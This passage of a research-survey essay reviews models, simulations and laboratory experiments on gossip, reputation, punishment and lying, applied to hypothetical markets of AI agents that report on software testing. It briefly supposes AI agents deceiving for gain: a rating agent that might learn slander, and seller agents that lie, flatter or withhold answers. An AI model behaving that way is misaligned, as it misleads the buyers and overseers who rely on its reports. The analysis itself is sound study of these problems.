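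No humans took part, and the outcome was again cooperation. In a market of AI agents, the nearest equivalent might be an agent that the marketplace runs and that regularly buys from sellers. It would give everyone a common set of dealings to judge by. It would also concentrate mistakes, because an error by the agent would affect all its copies at once, as it does in the model.

### From helping to telling the truth

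We can apply these results to honesty by replacing "help" with "tell the truth". The cost c is then what an agent gives up by being truthful, such as the sale a seller loses by answering "no". The benefit b is what the listener gains from knowing the truth.

The most obvious change is that a lie is not visible when an agent tells it. In the donation game, a recipient knows at once that it got nothing, while a buyer may never learn that a "yes" was false. Suppose that other agents learn of a lie only with probability p, and that a known liar loses all future benefits. The condition for honesty then becomes

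p ≥ c(1 − δ²) / (δ(b − δc)),

which reduces to δ ≥ c/b when p = 1. With c = 2, b = 5 and δ = 0.5, the original condition holds comfortably, but agents stay honest only if at least 75% of lies come out. With δ = 0.95, 7% is enough. This leaves out honest agents that are wrongly blamed, and the honesty condition in the previous section shows how much they can matter.

Wrongful blame is also more likely here. Someone who watches a donor refuse may misread the act, but a buyer that correctly identifies a false "yes" still can't tell whether it was a lie or an honest mistake. An error rate of 1% is therefore probably optimistic. At 5%, simple standing leaves 19% of opinions about well-behaved agents bad, about twice as many as before. Under stern judging, opinions end up random at either rate, with good and bad equally likely.

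The standing rules treat refusing to help a bad agent as good conduct, so applying them literally to communication would also give an agent credit for lying to a liar. Members of a market should stop dealing with liars rather than lie to them in return. A market can encourage this by recording only whether an agent's messages were true, and by never counting a refusal to trade against the agent that refuses. The objection to image scoring then largely disappears, because Y can drop a lying seller without damaging its own record, and a simple tally of true and false messages may be good enough. The objection returns if sellers can give bad ratings to buyers that refused to trade with them.

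Finally, the judges' verdicts are messages too, and an agent can choose them for its own benefit. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) presents a learning method that does this explicitly. The agent plays a donation game in which recipients also send a rating of the donor. It works out how each of its ratings will change other agents' later behaviour, and adjusts them to raise its total reward. In a fixed population that judged by a leading-eight rule, it reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Several standard learning methods failed to learn any rule that depended on context. The agent learned to rate others sensibly in that population because doing so raised its reward. Its objective contains no term for accuracy, so the same method would presumably learn slander in a population where slander raised its reward.

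### A simulation in which agents talk only about honesty

Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, modelled truthfulness directly. Their agents are simple programs, not language models. They talk in pairs, and only about how honest some agent is, who may be one of the speakers. Each agent tells the truth with a fixed frequency and tries to estimate everyone else's. When agents lie, they praise their friends and criticize their enemies. An agent's friends are those that have recently spoken better of it than most.

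Listeners have few clues about whether a statement is honest, and nobody can check it against outside facts. Liars "blush" 10% of the time, which gives them away. Listeners treat a statement that makes the speaker look worse than they expected as a confession, and so as honest. Without either clue, they consider the speaker's reputation and how far the message departs from what they already believe.

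The main runs had three agents. One told the truth 97% of the time, another 80%, and the third lied in most of its statements. Enßlin and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of the third agent's possible strategies. Its average reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.2 when it had no special strategy and about 0.4 when it lied in every statement. An agent that occasionally tells the truth will sometimes admit to being dishonest, which a constant liar never does.

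Flattery worked best on average. The flatterer mostly praised the less reputed agents to their faces and became their friend. Those agents lied more often, and they then praised the flatterer to others. Seeking out the most trusted agent and talking about oneself was riskier. In about half the runs, opinions froze early and the boaster never became well regarded. But it reached a reputation above 0.95 twice as often as the flatterer and ten times as often as a liar that used neither strategy.

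The most honest agent did not always benefit from its honesty. Even without a special liar, its reputation averaged only about 0.65 and tended to end near either 0.93 or 0.33. It said what it believed more often than the others did, so it contradicted them more often, and they took the contradictions for lies.

Repetition could also wear down sceptical listeners. In separate runs, one agent sent every listener the same exaggerated claim about its own honesty 75 times. At first, sceptics trusted it less. But listeners judged how suspiciously surprising a claim was by comparing it with their last ten messages, so after about five repetitions it no longer stood out. The initially most sceptical listener changed its view the most. Honest conversation among the listeners helped them resist somewhat. It helped more when one of them kept track of what the speaker seemed to believe, because that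 listener eventually recognised the propaganda and convinced the others.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real agents. Enßlin and colleagues chose the strategies and the rules for detecting lies by hand, and describe them as ad hoc. The advantage of the special strategies shrank in groups of four or five, where attacking enemies gave a higher average reputation than flattery. Agents never switched strategy to gain more, and the only penalty for lying was not being believed. Still, the simulation shows what may happen to a reputation system built entirely from opinions about opinions. If a buyer sometimes tests a component itself, the system also has test results, which flattery can't change.

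### Who pays to punish

All the judging rules above punish by withholding help. Other punishments cost the punisher something. Suppose a buyer must spend 3 to prove that a seller lied, and the resulting fine prevents lies that would have cost each of 100 buyers 1. The group gains 100 for the 3 spent. But the buyer that brings the case ends up 2 worse off, while the other 99 each gain 1 for doing nothing. This is second-order free riding, and if every buyer waits for another to act, the seller is never fined.

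One way to sustain punishment is to punish those who fail to punish. Axelrod (1986) simulated this in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*. Players could cheat, and any player who saw it could punish the cheat, losing 2 points to take away 9. Under this rule alone, punishing tended to die out and cheating came back. When players could also punish anyone who had let a cheat go, a norm against cheating held in all his runs, but these lasted only 100 generations. Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the model in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* and found that running it longer or slightly changing some of the parameters could reverse the result.

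If agents must punish those who fail to punish, someone must also punish those who neglect that duty, and so on without end. Boyd and Richerson (1992) addressed this regress by modelling a single strategy that punishes every kind of failure, including a failure to punish. Once the strategy is common, an agent that doesn't punish becomes a target, so punishment can last even in sizeable groups. The drawback is that the strategy can enforce any behaviour, useful or not, as the paper's title indicates (*Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*). A market could use it to enforce truthful reports or praise for the biggest seller. It also requires agents to know who failed to punish whom, which is harder to observe than the original offence.

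#### Punishing by withholding help

In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) model a way to punish without making the punisher worse off. Members of a group first decide whether to contribute to a joint project, and then have many chances to help one another individually. They refuse help to anyone who didn't contribute. A member who refuses keeps c, the payoff they would have given up by helping, so nobody gains by leaving the punishment to others. The threat of refusal can keep contributions going if future help is worth more than the contribution.

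This depends on the others seeing the refusal as justified, so it needs something like standing and a fair amount of agreement. The buyer must also be able to refuse without losing much, which isn't the case when there is only one possible supplier. And refusal removes only the burden of carrying out the punishment. Somebody still has to test the component and read the logs, and each buyer would prefer that somebody else did.

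#### Paying into a fund

Agents can instead pay for enforcement in advance, as people do when they fund a police force. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) compared such pooled punishment with punishment by individuals. A fund is less efficient because it costs money even when there is nobody to punish, but it exposes free riders, the agents that haven't paid, even when everyone behaves. With individual punishment, agents that would never punish can't be identified until someone misbehaves.

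In their model, individual punishers do better than the fund unless the fund also punishes those who don't pay into it. A marketplace can easily do this by taking a fee from every sale and refusing to list sellers that won't pay. It then has to make sure that whoever spends the money looks for lies, but a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale may have little incentive to find many.

#### Paying agents that find violations

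In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) designed a system in which agents check one another's posts and earn tokens for finding violations. Each agent pays one token to publish a post. A randomly chosen volunteer checks the post before it appears, and if it breaks a rule, the volunteer earns a reward and the post isn't published. Agents can't publish without tokens, so those running low volunteer. The rules might forbid inaccurate posts, so the design can cover whether messages are true, though not whether their senders meant to deceive.

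If violations are accidental, rewarding volunteers for finding them can catch them all. If 20% of posts break a rule without their authors knowing, the reward for finding one is 5 tokens, so a check earns 1 token on average, which is also the price of a post. Volunteers then check every post and find every violation.

If violations are deliberate, perfect enforcement is impossible. If the system caught every violation, nobody would attempt one, so monitors would earn nothing and stop checking, and violations would become worthwhile again. Alechina and colleagues therefore aim for a low rate of violations, which the designer can set as close to zero as it likes but not at zero. Suppose a false post is worth 4 to its poster if it gets through, a true one is worth 1, and the tolerated rate of false posts is 2%. The system checks 75% of posts, so a false post earns 4 × 25% = 1 on average, and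 posters have no reason to prefer either kind. A monitor that finds a false post earns 50 tokens. If the observed rate of false posts rises to 4%, the system checks 87.5% of posts, and if it falls to 1%, the system checks only 50%.

Agents also gain nothing by leaving and coming back under new names, because the scheme uses no fines or bans and newcomers start with no tokens. Colluding agents could approve one another's false posts, but the system picks monitors at random. If 50 of 1,000 agents collude, a colluder's post goes to another colluder about 5% of the time, which is more than the tolerated 2%. If two monitors must both approve each post, the chance that both are colluders is about 0.2%.

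If agents hold too many tokens, the system stops because nobody volunteers. The agents also keep the accounts jointly, so in the basic version a single agent that lies about the balances can halt everything. Known methods for reaching agreement among unreliable computers can prevent this second failure.

The most important assumption is that a monitor can prove a violation with evidence that anyone can check almost instantly. A monitor without evidence earns nothing, so false accusations aren't profitable and nobody needs to monitor the monitors. The scheme works well for a claim that a component passes a public test, since a monitor can run the test and publish the result, but it doesn't work for claims about what a seller intends to do. For cases without such proof, Alechina and colleagues describe a related design in which a violation is whatever most of the community would find unacceptable.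 That may be a reasonable standard for rude comments, but a majority can be wrong about whether a seller ran its tests.

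## Laboratory experiments on gossip, exclusion and punishment among people

In the models, sanctions often fail because selfish agents leave punishment to others. Experiments can show what people do in the same position. Nearly all measure cooperation, and most use a game in which players make no claims that could be true or false.

### The public goods game

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, gave four players 10 points each and let them choose how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and shared it equally among the four. If everyone contributes everything, the fund grows from 40 points to 80 and each player ends with 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the fund grows from 30 to 60 and pays each player 15. The fourth player, a free rider, also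 keeps the original 10 and ends with 25.

Each contributed point therefore returns 2 points to the group but only half a point to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do.

Many experiments add a second stage in which players can pay to reduce one another's earnings, often by 3 points for each point spent. If one contributor spends 4 points on the free rider, the free rider drops from 25 to 13 and the punisher from 15 to 11. The group's total falls by 16, from 70 to 54. If the free rider then starts contributing, the total rises to 80 a round, 10 more than before punishment, so the group needs two rounds to make up the loss. The punisher earns 5 more a round and recovers the 4 points in one round if the group stays together, but gets nothing back if players move to new groups.

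Without gossip or sanctions, contributions usually start fairly high and then fall. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, saw this in groups of 16 students, who contributed 67% of their money in the first round, 31% in the third and 8% in the fifteenth.

The computer normally shows players exactly what the others in their group contributed. Nobody can hide a low contribution, blame someone else for it or come back under a new name. This makes punishment much easier than it would be in a market, where buyers trying to work out whether a seller lied about its tests would have far less evidence. In the example, free riding gains a player 5 points and punishment takes away 12, so punishment deters a selfish player only if it is at least 42 percentage points more likely to hit a free rider than a contributor. With a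 perfect record of contributions, that difference can be 100 percentage points.

### Reputation and gossip

Wedekind and Milinski ran the donation game as an experiment in 2000. Their 79 participants, in groups of about ten, decided whether to give money to a partner after seeing the partner's image score, a running tally of past giving and refusing. They were more likely to give to partners with higher scores. *Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) repeated the experiment with 60 people. Each donation cost the donor 50 pence and gave the partner £2. On average, partners who received money scored 0.92 points above their group's average for the round, and those refused scored 0.46 below it. Nine earlier experiments with modified designs had also found that people favour partners with good records, although five of them shared authors with the original.

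The effect in the replication was not very robust. The comparison had to leave out 11 people who always gave or always refused, and a second analysis found a significant effect only if it left them out too. A good reputation also did not clearly increase earnings, since players' final scores had no significant correlation with what they earned. Twelve rounds may have been too few for generosity to pay off, but a selfish player in this game would still have had little reason to build a good reputation.

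People may also judge donors more crudely than the successful models require. Two early experiments tested whether people use a standing rule, which excuses a donor for refusing to help a cheat, and only one found evidence that they do.

In these games the experimenters supplied the record. In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues, 2007), players wrote it themselves. The participants were 126 biology students in groups of nine. A donor could pay €1.25 to give a partner €2. In some rounds, players saw six of another player's decisions and wrote a comment of up to 50 characters, which a later player read before deciding whether to give.

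The comments were broadly accurate. Writers who had seen more generous decisions wrote more favourable comments, though they had no money to gain by lying. But much of the information was lost. When players saw the six decisions themselves, they gave to roughly 27% of partners who had always refused and 79% of partners who had always given. When they read only a comment on those decisions, the figures were about 48% and 60%, and the remaining trend was not statistically significant. These percentages come from lines fitted to the data. Several comments about the same person might have preserved more information, but each reader saw only one.

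Gossip also swayed players who could see how their partner had actually behaved. In some rounds, they saw a partner's six decisions together with a comment supposedly about those decisions. The experimenters had taken the comments from preliminary sessions, choosing some flattering ones ("generous player!") and some insulting ones ("nasty miser"). Players gave 62% of the time when they saw only the decisions, 75% when they also saw praise and 50% when they also saw an insult. 44% of participants made different decisions in the two rounds with comments, and about four in five of those gave after the praise and refused after the insult.

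In another round, players read a comment about their partner and a second comment about the person who wrote the first. Praise or criticism of the writer made no significant difference to how much players gave. A reputation system that relies on readers to discount unreliable reporters may therefore work poorly among people. A false accusation might also hurt a seller even when buyers can see its test results, although the experiment measured how much players gave, not what they believed.

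In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) recruited 265 people online to play four rounds of a public goods game. Some players could send notes about group members to those members' future partners, some could punish, some could do both, and some could do neither. Players contributed about 17% more when gossip was possible, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Punishment had no clear overall effect on contributions, though players who could be punished tended to contribute more in the last two rounds.

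The difference in earnings was much clearer. Gossip raised average earnings from 56 points to 64, while punishment cut them from 65 to 55. People earned about 15 points less with punishment alone than with neither punishment nor gossip, and adding gossip recovered 13 of those points. These results partly reflect the experiment's design, in which gossip was free but each point spent on punishment also took 3 from someone else.

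Players then moved on to a trust game without gossip or punishment, in which an investor sends points to a partner who may return some of them. Those who had been able to gossip earlier sent 7.9 points on average, compared with 6.4 for the others. They also returned more as partners, 40% of the points compared with 32%. Wu and colleagues suggest that gossip can sustain cooperation after it stops. Players made no promises in this game, so returning points only resembles keeping one's word.

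A later experiment casts doubt on how widely gossip helps. According to *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, earlier experiments had compared gossip with having no reputations at all. The paper's own experiment found that gossip mostly lowers cooperation unless the people who spread it want to help others, and competing sellers would often have the opposite motive.

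### Voting people out

Feinberg and colleagues studied exclusion as well as gossip. Their 216 participants each played three games of six rounds, with new partners every round. One was the basic public goods game. In another, players could send a note about one member of their group to that person's next partners. In the third, recipients of the notes could also vote to exclude one member from the coming round. Two votes were enough, and the excluded player earned nothing that round.

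| Game | Average contribution in round 1 (of 10) | Average total over six rounds (of 60) | Trend over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 | falling |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 | falling |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 | rising |

Players contributed more from the first round, before anyone had written a note or voted, so the threat alone had some effect. Gossip by itself raised contributions but did not stop them from declining over time. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that players who read about a free rider may have held back for fear of exploitation, and that being able to remove the free rider took away this reason to hold back.

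Exclusion also seems to have changed how excluded players behaved. They contributed 2.9 points more in the round after their exclusion than in the round before it, while the other players raised their contributions by only 0.3. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, because groups tended to exclude people just after an unusually low contribution. But players who began by contributing less than half their points raised their average contribution from 2.7 to 7.8 by the last round.

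Players were excluded from 15% of their rounds, and smaller groups produced less. Individual earnings in the exclusion game did not become the highest of the three games until round 5, and group earnings did not until round 6. In a market where agents deal with one another only briefly, exclusion might reduce trade overall.

Players generally singled out the right people in their notes. They wrote mostly about low contributors, unfavourable notes made exclusion more likely, and no group ever excluded its highest contributor. But players had little to gain from a false note, because they would not meet the same person again during that game. A seller's agent would have much more to gain from a false note about a competitor.

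Cinyabuguma and colleagues tested permanent expulsion with 128 students in groups of 16. After each of the first 14 rounds, players saw everyone's contributions and could vote against anyone. If at least half the group voted against a player, that player moved to a second group for the rest of the game and received half as much money each round. Some students first played without expulsion, and their contributions fell to 8%. When they then played with expulsion, contributions started at 83% and reached nearly 98% by the twelfth round. Other students played the expulsion game twice, and everyone still in the original group contributed everything in rounds 10 through 13 of the second game.

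This took few expulsions, between 1.25 and 4.5 per game on average. Players could see how many votes they had received, and those who received some, but too few to be expelled, usually took them as a warning and contributed more. Average earnings were higher than without expulsion, even counting the people in the second group, who soon stopped contributing.

Self-interest does not easily explain the voting. Expelled players had contributed about 6 experimental dollars on average in their last round, which was worth 1.20 to every other member. With ten rounds to go, expelling such a player could cost each remaining member up to 12 experimental dollars, and those who voted for a successful expulsion also paid a fee of 25 experimental cents. In a game, 78% of players voted at least once, although nobody would vote or fear a vote if all players were selfish and knew it. The 22% who never voted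 may have been second-order free riders, but players who contributed more cast fewer votes against low contributors. Being honest and being willing to enforce honesty may therefore be separate traits.

Cooperation in this experiment lasted almost to the end, then fell sharply in round 15, when no further vote could follow. In theory, a known last round should undo cooperation from the start. The result fits Kreps and Wilson's account, in which a little uncertainty about players' motives leads even selfish players to cooperate until near the end. The sharp fall also suggests that fear of expulsion had produced much of the cooperation. Cinyabuguma and colleagues note that contributions fall much less at the end in experiments where players can talk, and conclude that the threat of expulsion may have kept trust from developing.

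A follow-up, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed only one expulsion vote, after round 5 of 15. In one version, players also voted after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained. The prospect of this second vote increased contributions in the rounds before it. A marketplace that reviews its sellers only once may therefore need a later threat to keep the remaining sellers behaving well.

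### People who pay to punish strangers

In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) designed an experiment in which players could not gain by punishing others. The 240 students played in groups of four and never met the same person twice, so if a free rider reformed, only strangers benefited. Even so, 84% of the students punished someone at least once, which selfish players would not have done. In about three-quarters of the punishments, an above-average contributor punished a below-average one. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell when it was not.

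In an earlier experiment by the same pair, some groups kept the same members throughout. When punishment was possible, 82.5% of the players in those groups contributed everything in the last round. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of players contributed nothing in the last round.

Fehr and Gächter concluded that anger at free riders drove the punishment. Anger prevents second-order free riding, because people who enjoy punishing a cheat, or can't bear to let one go, don't leave it to others. The result may not apply to AI agents, because an operator that instructs its agent to maximise profit gives it no comparable motive to punish.

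The punishers in these experiments had lost money to a free rider in their own group, unlike a marketplace or an uninvolved buyer. *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004) tested whether people who had lost nothing would also punish, by adding an onlooker who could pay to fine someone for mistreating another player. Up to roughly 60% of onlookers fined players who had failed to cooperate, but victims with the same power punished much more strongly.

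Carpenter and Matthews point out in *Norm Enforcement* that the onlookers' fines were too small to make antisocial behaviour unprofitable, though this may be because each case had only one onlooker. If, for example, exploiting someone gains 10 points and the average onlooker takes away 6, the exploiter still gains 4. A second onlooker who punished equally would turn that gain into a loss of 2. But the second onlooker could leave the punishing to the first, and then adding onlookers would not increase punishment.

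### Punishing cooperators, and revenge

People sometimes punish those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 participants in 16 places. In every place, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. This antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and common in Athens and Muscat. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 5.7 points out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Where players often punished cooperators, allowing punishment did little to raise contributions. Antisocial punishment was more common where people had weaker norms of civic cooperation and less confidence in the rule of law.

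Voting seems to protect cooperators from spiteful punishment. In an experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, a few players voted to expel high contributors, but never as many as half the group, and the players who were expelled were all among their group's lowest contributors. When players can punish individually, a spiteful player doesn't need anyone else to agree. However, the voting evidence comes from American students, who may punish cooperators less than people elsewhere do. Voting also protects an innocent player only if most of the majority know the facts, which they did here because the computer showed them.

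A punished player may also want revenge, but in most early experiments punishment was anonymous and ended the round, so players could not retaliate. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a third stage in which players could punish those who had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than if nobody had been able to punish. In a market, a buyer's agent may hesitate to report a lying seller if the seller can report the buyer in return.

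In models of second-order free riding, Axelrod's norms against cheating lasted when players also punished anyone who let a cheat go, and Boyd and Richerson's strategy depends on punishing non-punishers too. Kiyonari and Barclay (2008), in *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, looked for this behaviour in three experiments and did not find it. Participants did not punish people who failed to punish free riders, nor did they reward people who punished free riders. They did reward people who had rewarded cooperators, or punish people who had not.

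Contrary to the models, people punish even when they face no punishment for failing to, and they don't punish others who fail to. Enforcement among people seems to depend on a willingness to punish that varies between people and places, and that revenge can discourage. AI agents in a market could be programmed to punish those who fail to punish, but human behaviour provides little evidence that this would work well.

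### Whether punishment leaves groups better off

One of the largest experiments to date tested how much the effect of punishment depends on the rules of the game. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran public goods games with 7,100 people under 360 sets of conditions. They varied 14 features at once, including group size (2 to 20 players), number of rounds (1 to 30), the price of punishment and whether players could chat. They matched each game that allowed punishment with one that had the same rules but no punishment.

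Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everyone contributes everything. In a second wave, which used new conditions to check the first results, earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a decline that was not quite statistically significant. Earnings may have fallen partly because players already contributed a good deal without punishment, which left less room for improvement than in the groups whose contributions had collapsed.

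The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the second wave, punishment raised the score from 0.63 to 0.81 under the most favourable conditions and lowered it from 0.72 to 0.40 under the least favourable. Conditions also interacted. Longer games should give a group more time to recover what it spent on punishment, but how much the extra length helped depended on whether players could communicate. Alsobay and colleagues built statistical models that predicted the results of new games better than experts in the field did. Because the effect depends so much on conditions, it is risky to take one successful experiment as evidence that fines would help in a market with different rules.

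Many of the experiments described here used students, so they may exaggerate how much punishment increases cooperation. Bortolotti et al. (2015) compared students with the general population of the same area and found that students cooperated more than other people when punishment was possible and less when it was not.

The sums at stake were also small. In Feinberg and colleagues' experiment, a point was worth 2.5 cents, so free riding on three full contributors gained a player 12.5 cents in a round. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, a successful vote to expel someone cost about one US cent. Players may contribute or punish out of fairness when it costs them so little, but may behave differently when a single lie could win a large order.

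In Alsobay and colleagues' games, the best predictor of how punishment affected earnings was whether players could communicate. Players can use chat to make promises and accusations, so the effect of communication may depend partly on whether they believe each other. But contributions and earnings can't show whether players who promised to contribute meant it.

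## Laboratory experiments on lying when liars can be punished or avoided

To measure lying, an experimenter has to know the truth and record what people say about it. The sender-receiver game, a simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, makes both easy. Researchers have added punishment to the game to see whether the threat of it changes what senders say and whether receivers believe them.

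### The sender-receiver game

*Truth, trust, and sanctions* (Peeters, Vorsatz and Walzl, 2011) uses a version of the sender-receiver game in which a computer picks A or B at random and shows its pick only to the sender. The sender tells the receiver "A" or "B", truthfully or not, and the receiver then guesses the pick. A correct guess earns the receiver 5 points and the sender 1, and a wrong guess reverses these payoffs. The sender therefore gains when the receiver believes a lie or disbelieves the truth.

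If more than half of all messages were true, a selfish receiver would believe every one, and senders would gain by lying. If fewer than half were true, the receiver would do the opposite of what it heard, and senders would gain by telling the truth. Purely selfish players therefore settle at 50% true messages, which give the receiver no information. Even when 60% of messages are true, a receiver who believes them all guesses right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for one who ignores them.

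When punishment is allowed, the receiver learns the truth after guessing and can then reduce both players' points for that round to zero. A receiver who punishes after believing a lie loses 1 point, and the sender loses 5. Partners change at random every round, so a selfish receiver would never punish.

The threat of punishment could make senders lie less, make receivers believe messages more, or raise players' earnings. An experiment can find any one of these effects without the others.

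### Punishing the lie as well as the loss

*Truth or Consequences* (Brandts and Charness, 2003) separated punishment for lying from punishment for a bad deal. The sender first announced either a generous or a selfish action and then chose one. The generous action gave the sender 6 points and the receiver 9, and the selfish one gave the sender 12 and the receiver 3, unless the receiver opted out. Hardly any receivers did. A receiver left with 3 points could give up 1 to cut the sender's payoff from 12 to 2. These payoffs were the same whatever the sender had announced, so a difference in punishment had to come from the announcement. The 212 participants in Berkeley each played once as sender and once as receiver, with different partners.

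Some receivers decided whether to punish after learning what the sender had done. They punished 9 of the 16 senders (56%) who had falsely announced the generous action, and 6 of the 22 (27%) who had openly announced the selfish one. Other receivers said in advance what they would do in each case, and their punishment rates were 28% for the false announcement and 12% for the open one. The numbers are small, but the difference between the two cases is statistically significant when both groups of receivers are combined. Receivers nearly always made the same move whatever they had been told, so most were punishing a lie that had not changed their earnings.

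Senders who acted selfishly earned more if they had announced the selfish action than if they had lied. In sessions where receivers decided after the fact, they averaged about 8.7 points if they had announced it and 6.4 if they had lied. Lying was not clearly worse than keeping a generous promise. Keeping the promise earned 6.5 points in those sessions, about the same as lying, but in sessions where receivers decided in advance, it earned 6.1 and lying earned 8.9.

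Every session allowed punishment, so the experiment can't show whether the threat of punishment reduced lying. It also didn't record what senders planned to do, so some senders whose announcements proved false may have changed their minds rather than lied.

In a market, the punisher would often be a party the lie did not harm, such as the marketplace. Ohtsubo, Masuda and colleagues (2010) ran two experiments on whether onlookers would pay to punish people who violated norms of honesty, and found that they would (*Dishonesty invites costly third-party punishment*). Peeters and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Xiao, in which 19 of 27 third parties punished only false messages. So some people are willing to punish lies that did not harm them, but these results don't show that onlookers punish often or heavily enough to deter lying.

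### Punishment raised belief more than truthfulness

Two experiments at Maastricht University compared the game with and without punishment. In *Enjoy the Silence*, Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009) had 240 students play 50 rounds with the same payoffs of 5 and 1. Half of the sessions allowed punishment. Senders could also stay silent for a fee, which was 0.1 points in some sessions and 0.5 in others. Peeters and colleagues had 160 students play 60 rounds in which the computer assigned them to a setting with or without punishment, then 40 in which they chose the setting.

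Each cell in the table gives the result without punishment, followed by the result with it.

| Experiment | Messages that were true | Messages that receivers believed | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peeters and colleagues, assigned setting | 54%, 58% | 56%, 73% | 3.00, 2.50 points a round |
| Peeters and colleagues, chosen setting | 55%, 62% | 50%, 86% | 3.00, 2.42 points a round |
| Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, silence fee 0.1 | 52%, 65% | 55%, 77% | €10.1, €8.6 a session |
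| Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, silence fee 0.5 | 54%, 57% | 57%, 72% | €9.9, €8.5 a session |

Receivers believed far more messages when they could punish, but the messages were only a little more truthful. Peeters and colleagues found two increases in truthfulness, neither of them statistically significant. The largest increase in the table, from 52% to 65%, seems to come from a minority of groups, because the median group rose only from about 53% to 57%. In an earlier experiment by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz, where senders had to say something, punishment did not significantly change truth-telling.

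#### Silence replaced some of the lies

The percentages of true messages leave out senders who said nothing, and punishment made silence more common. Silence rose from 10% of turns to 22% with the lower fee, and from 10% to 18% with the higher one. Most of the senders who stopped lying seem to have stayed silent instead of telling the truth. As a share of all turns, lies fell from about 43% to 27% with the lower fee, while true messages rose only from 46% to 50%. With the higher fee, lies fell from about 41% to 36%, and true messages also fell, from 48% to 46%.

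With the lower fee, senders earned the most by staying silent when receivers could punish. They averaged 2.64 points a round for silence, compared with 2.28 for lying and 1.73 for telling the truth. Receivers who guessed wrong after a silent turn punished the sender only about 10% of the time.

In a marketplace that fines false answers, sellers' agents might likewise reply that they have no information about testing. The buyer is still better off if it treats a missing answer as a "no". But if most sellers stop answering, the honest ones need another way to show that they ran the tests.

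#### Trust made lying pay again

The average rates that Peeters and colleagues report suggest why punishment did so little for truthfulness. In the first 60 rounds, receivers punished 47% of the lies they had believed. They also punished 15% of the true messages they had wrongly disbelieved, even though the sender had done nothing wrong. Suppose receivers had gone on believing 56% of messages, as they did without punishment. A lie would then have earned the sender

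0.56 × 0.53 × 5 + 0.44 × 1 = 1.9 points,

and the truth

0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.85 × 5 = 2.4 points.

So punishment at that rate was enough to make lying unprofitable. But receivers who could punish believed 73% of messages. At that level of trust, senders earned about 2.2 points for a lie and 1.9 for the truth, so lying was profitable again. To deter it, receivers would have had to punish about 56% of the lies they believed.

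The same thing could happen wherever a new penalty reassures buyers. A fine that would deter sellers from lying to suspicious buyers may be too small once those buyers become more trusting, because each lie is then more likely to lead to a sale.

#### Nobody gained

Average earnings were 14–19% lower with punishment in every comparison. Calculated from the average rates in the first 60 rounds, receivers' earnings were about 3.0 points a round with or without punishment, while senders' earnings fell from about 3.0 to about 2.0. Receivers gained a little from the extra truth and trust but spent that gain on punishing.

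This result depends heavily on the design. The two players' points always add up to 6 before punishment, so honesty can only move points from the sender to the receiver, and punishment can only destroy them. Brandts and Charness's game has the same feature, since the generous and selfish actions both produce 15 points in total. In a market for software components, a true answer can prevent a purchase that harms the buyer more than it helps the seller, and honesty gives sellers a reason to run tests. Punishment might therefore create more value than it destroys in such a market, but these experiments couldn't have shown that.

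### The people who tell the truth

In all of these experiments, the people who punished lies also told fewer of them. Among Brandts and Charness's participants, 41% of those who had not lied as senders punished a lie as receivers, compared with 11% of those who had lied. In *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game* (2004), Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz found that participants who paid to punish liars told the truth more often than theory predicts, while the others behaved much as selfish players would.

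Peeters and colleagues classified 53 of their 160 participants as "sanctioners" because they regularly punished lies they had believed. In the first 60 rounds, 64% of the sanctioners' messages were true when nobody could punish, and 73% were true when receivers could. For the other participants, the figures were 49% and 51%. The threat of punishment therefore made the sanctioners, who were already more honest, somewhat more so. It had almost no effect on the others, whose messages carried no information with or without it.

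This suggests that penalties of this size may not restrain a seller who is indifferent to lying. Much of the truthfulness in the table comes from people who dislike lying, but an operator can choose a model without that reluctance or remove it with instructions.

#### Choosing a market that punishes

When participants could choose, they entered the setting with punishment only 30% of the time. Sanctioners chose it in 51% of rounds and other participants in 20%. Their preference for it cost the sanctioners money. Excluding the show-up fee, they earned an average of €13.06 over the whole experiment, while the others earned €13.86.

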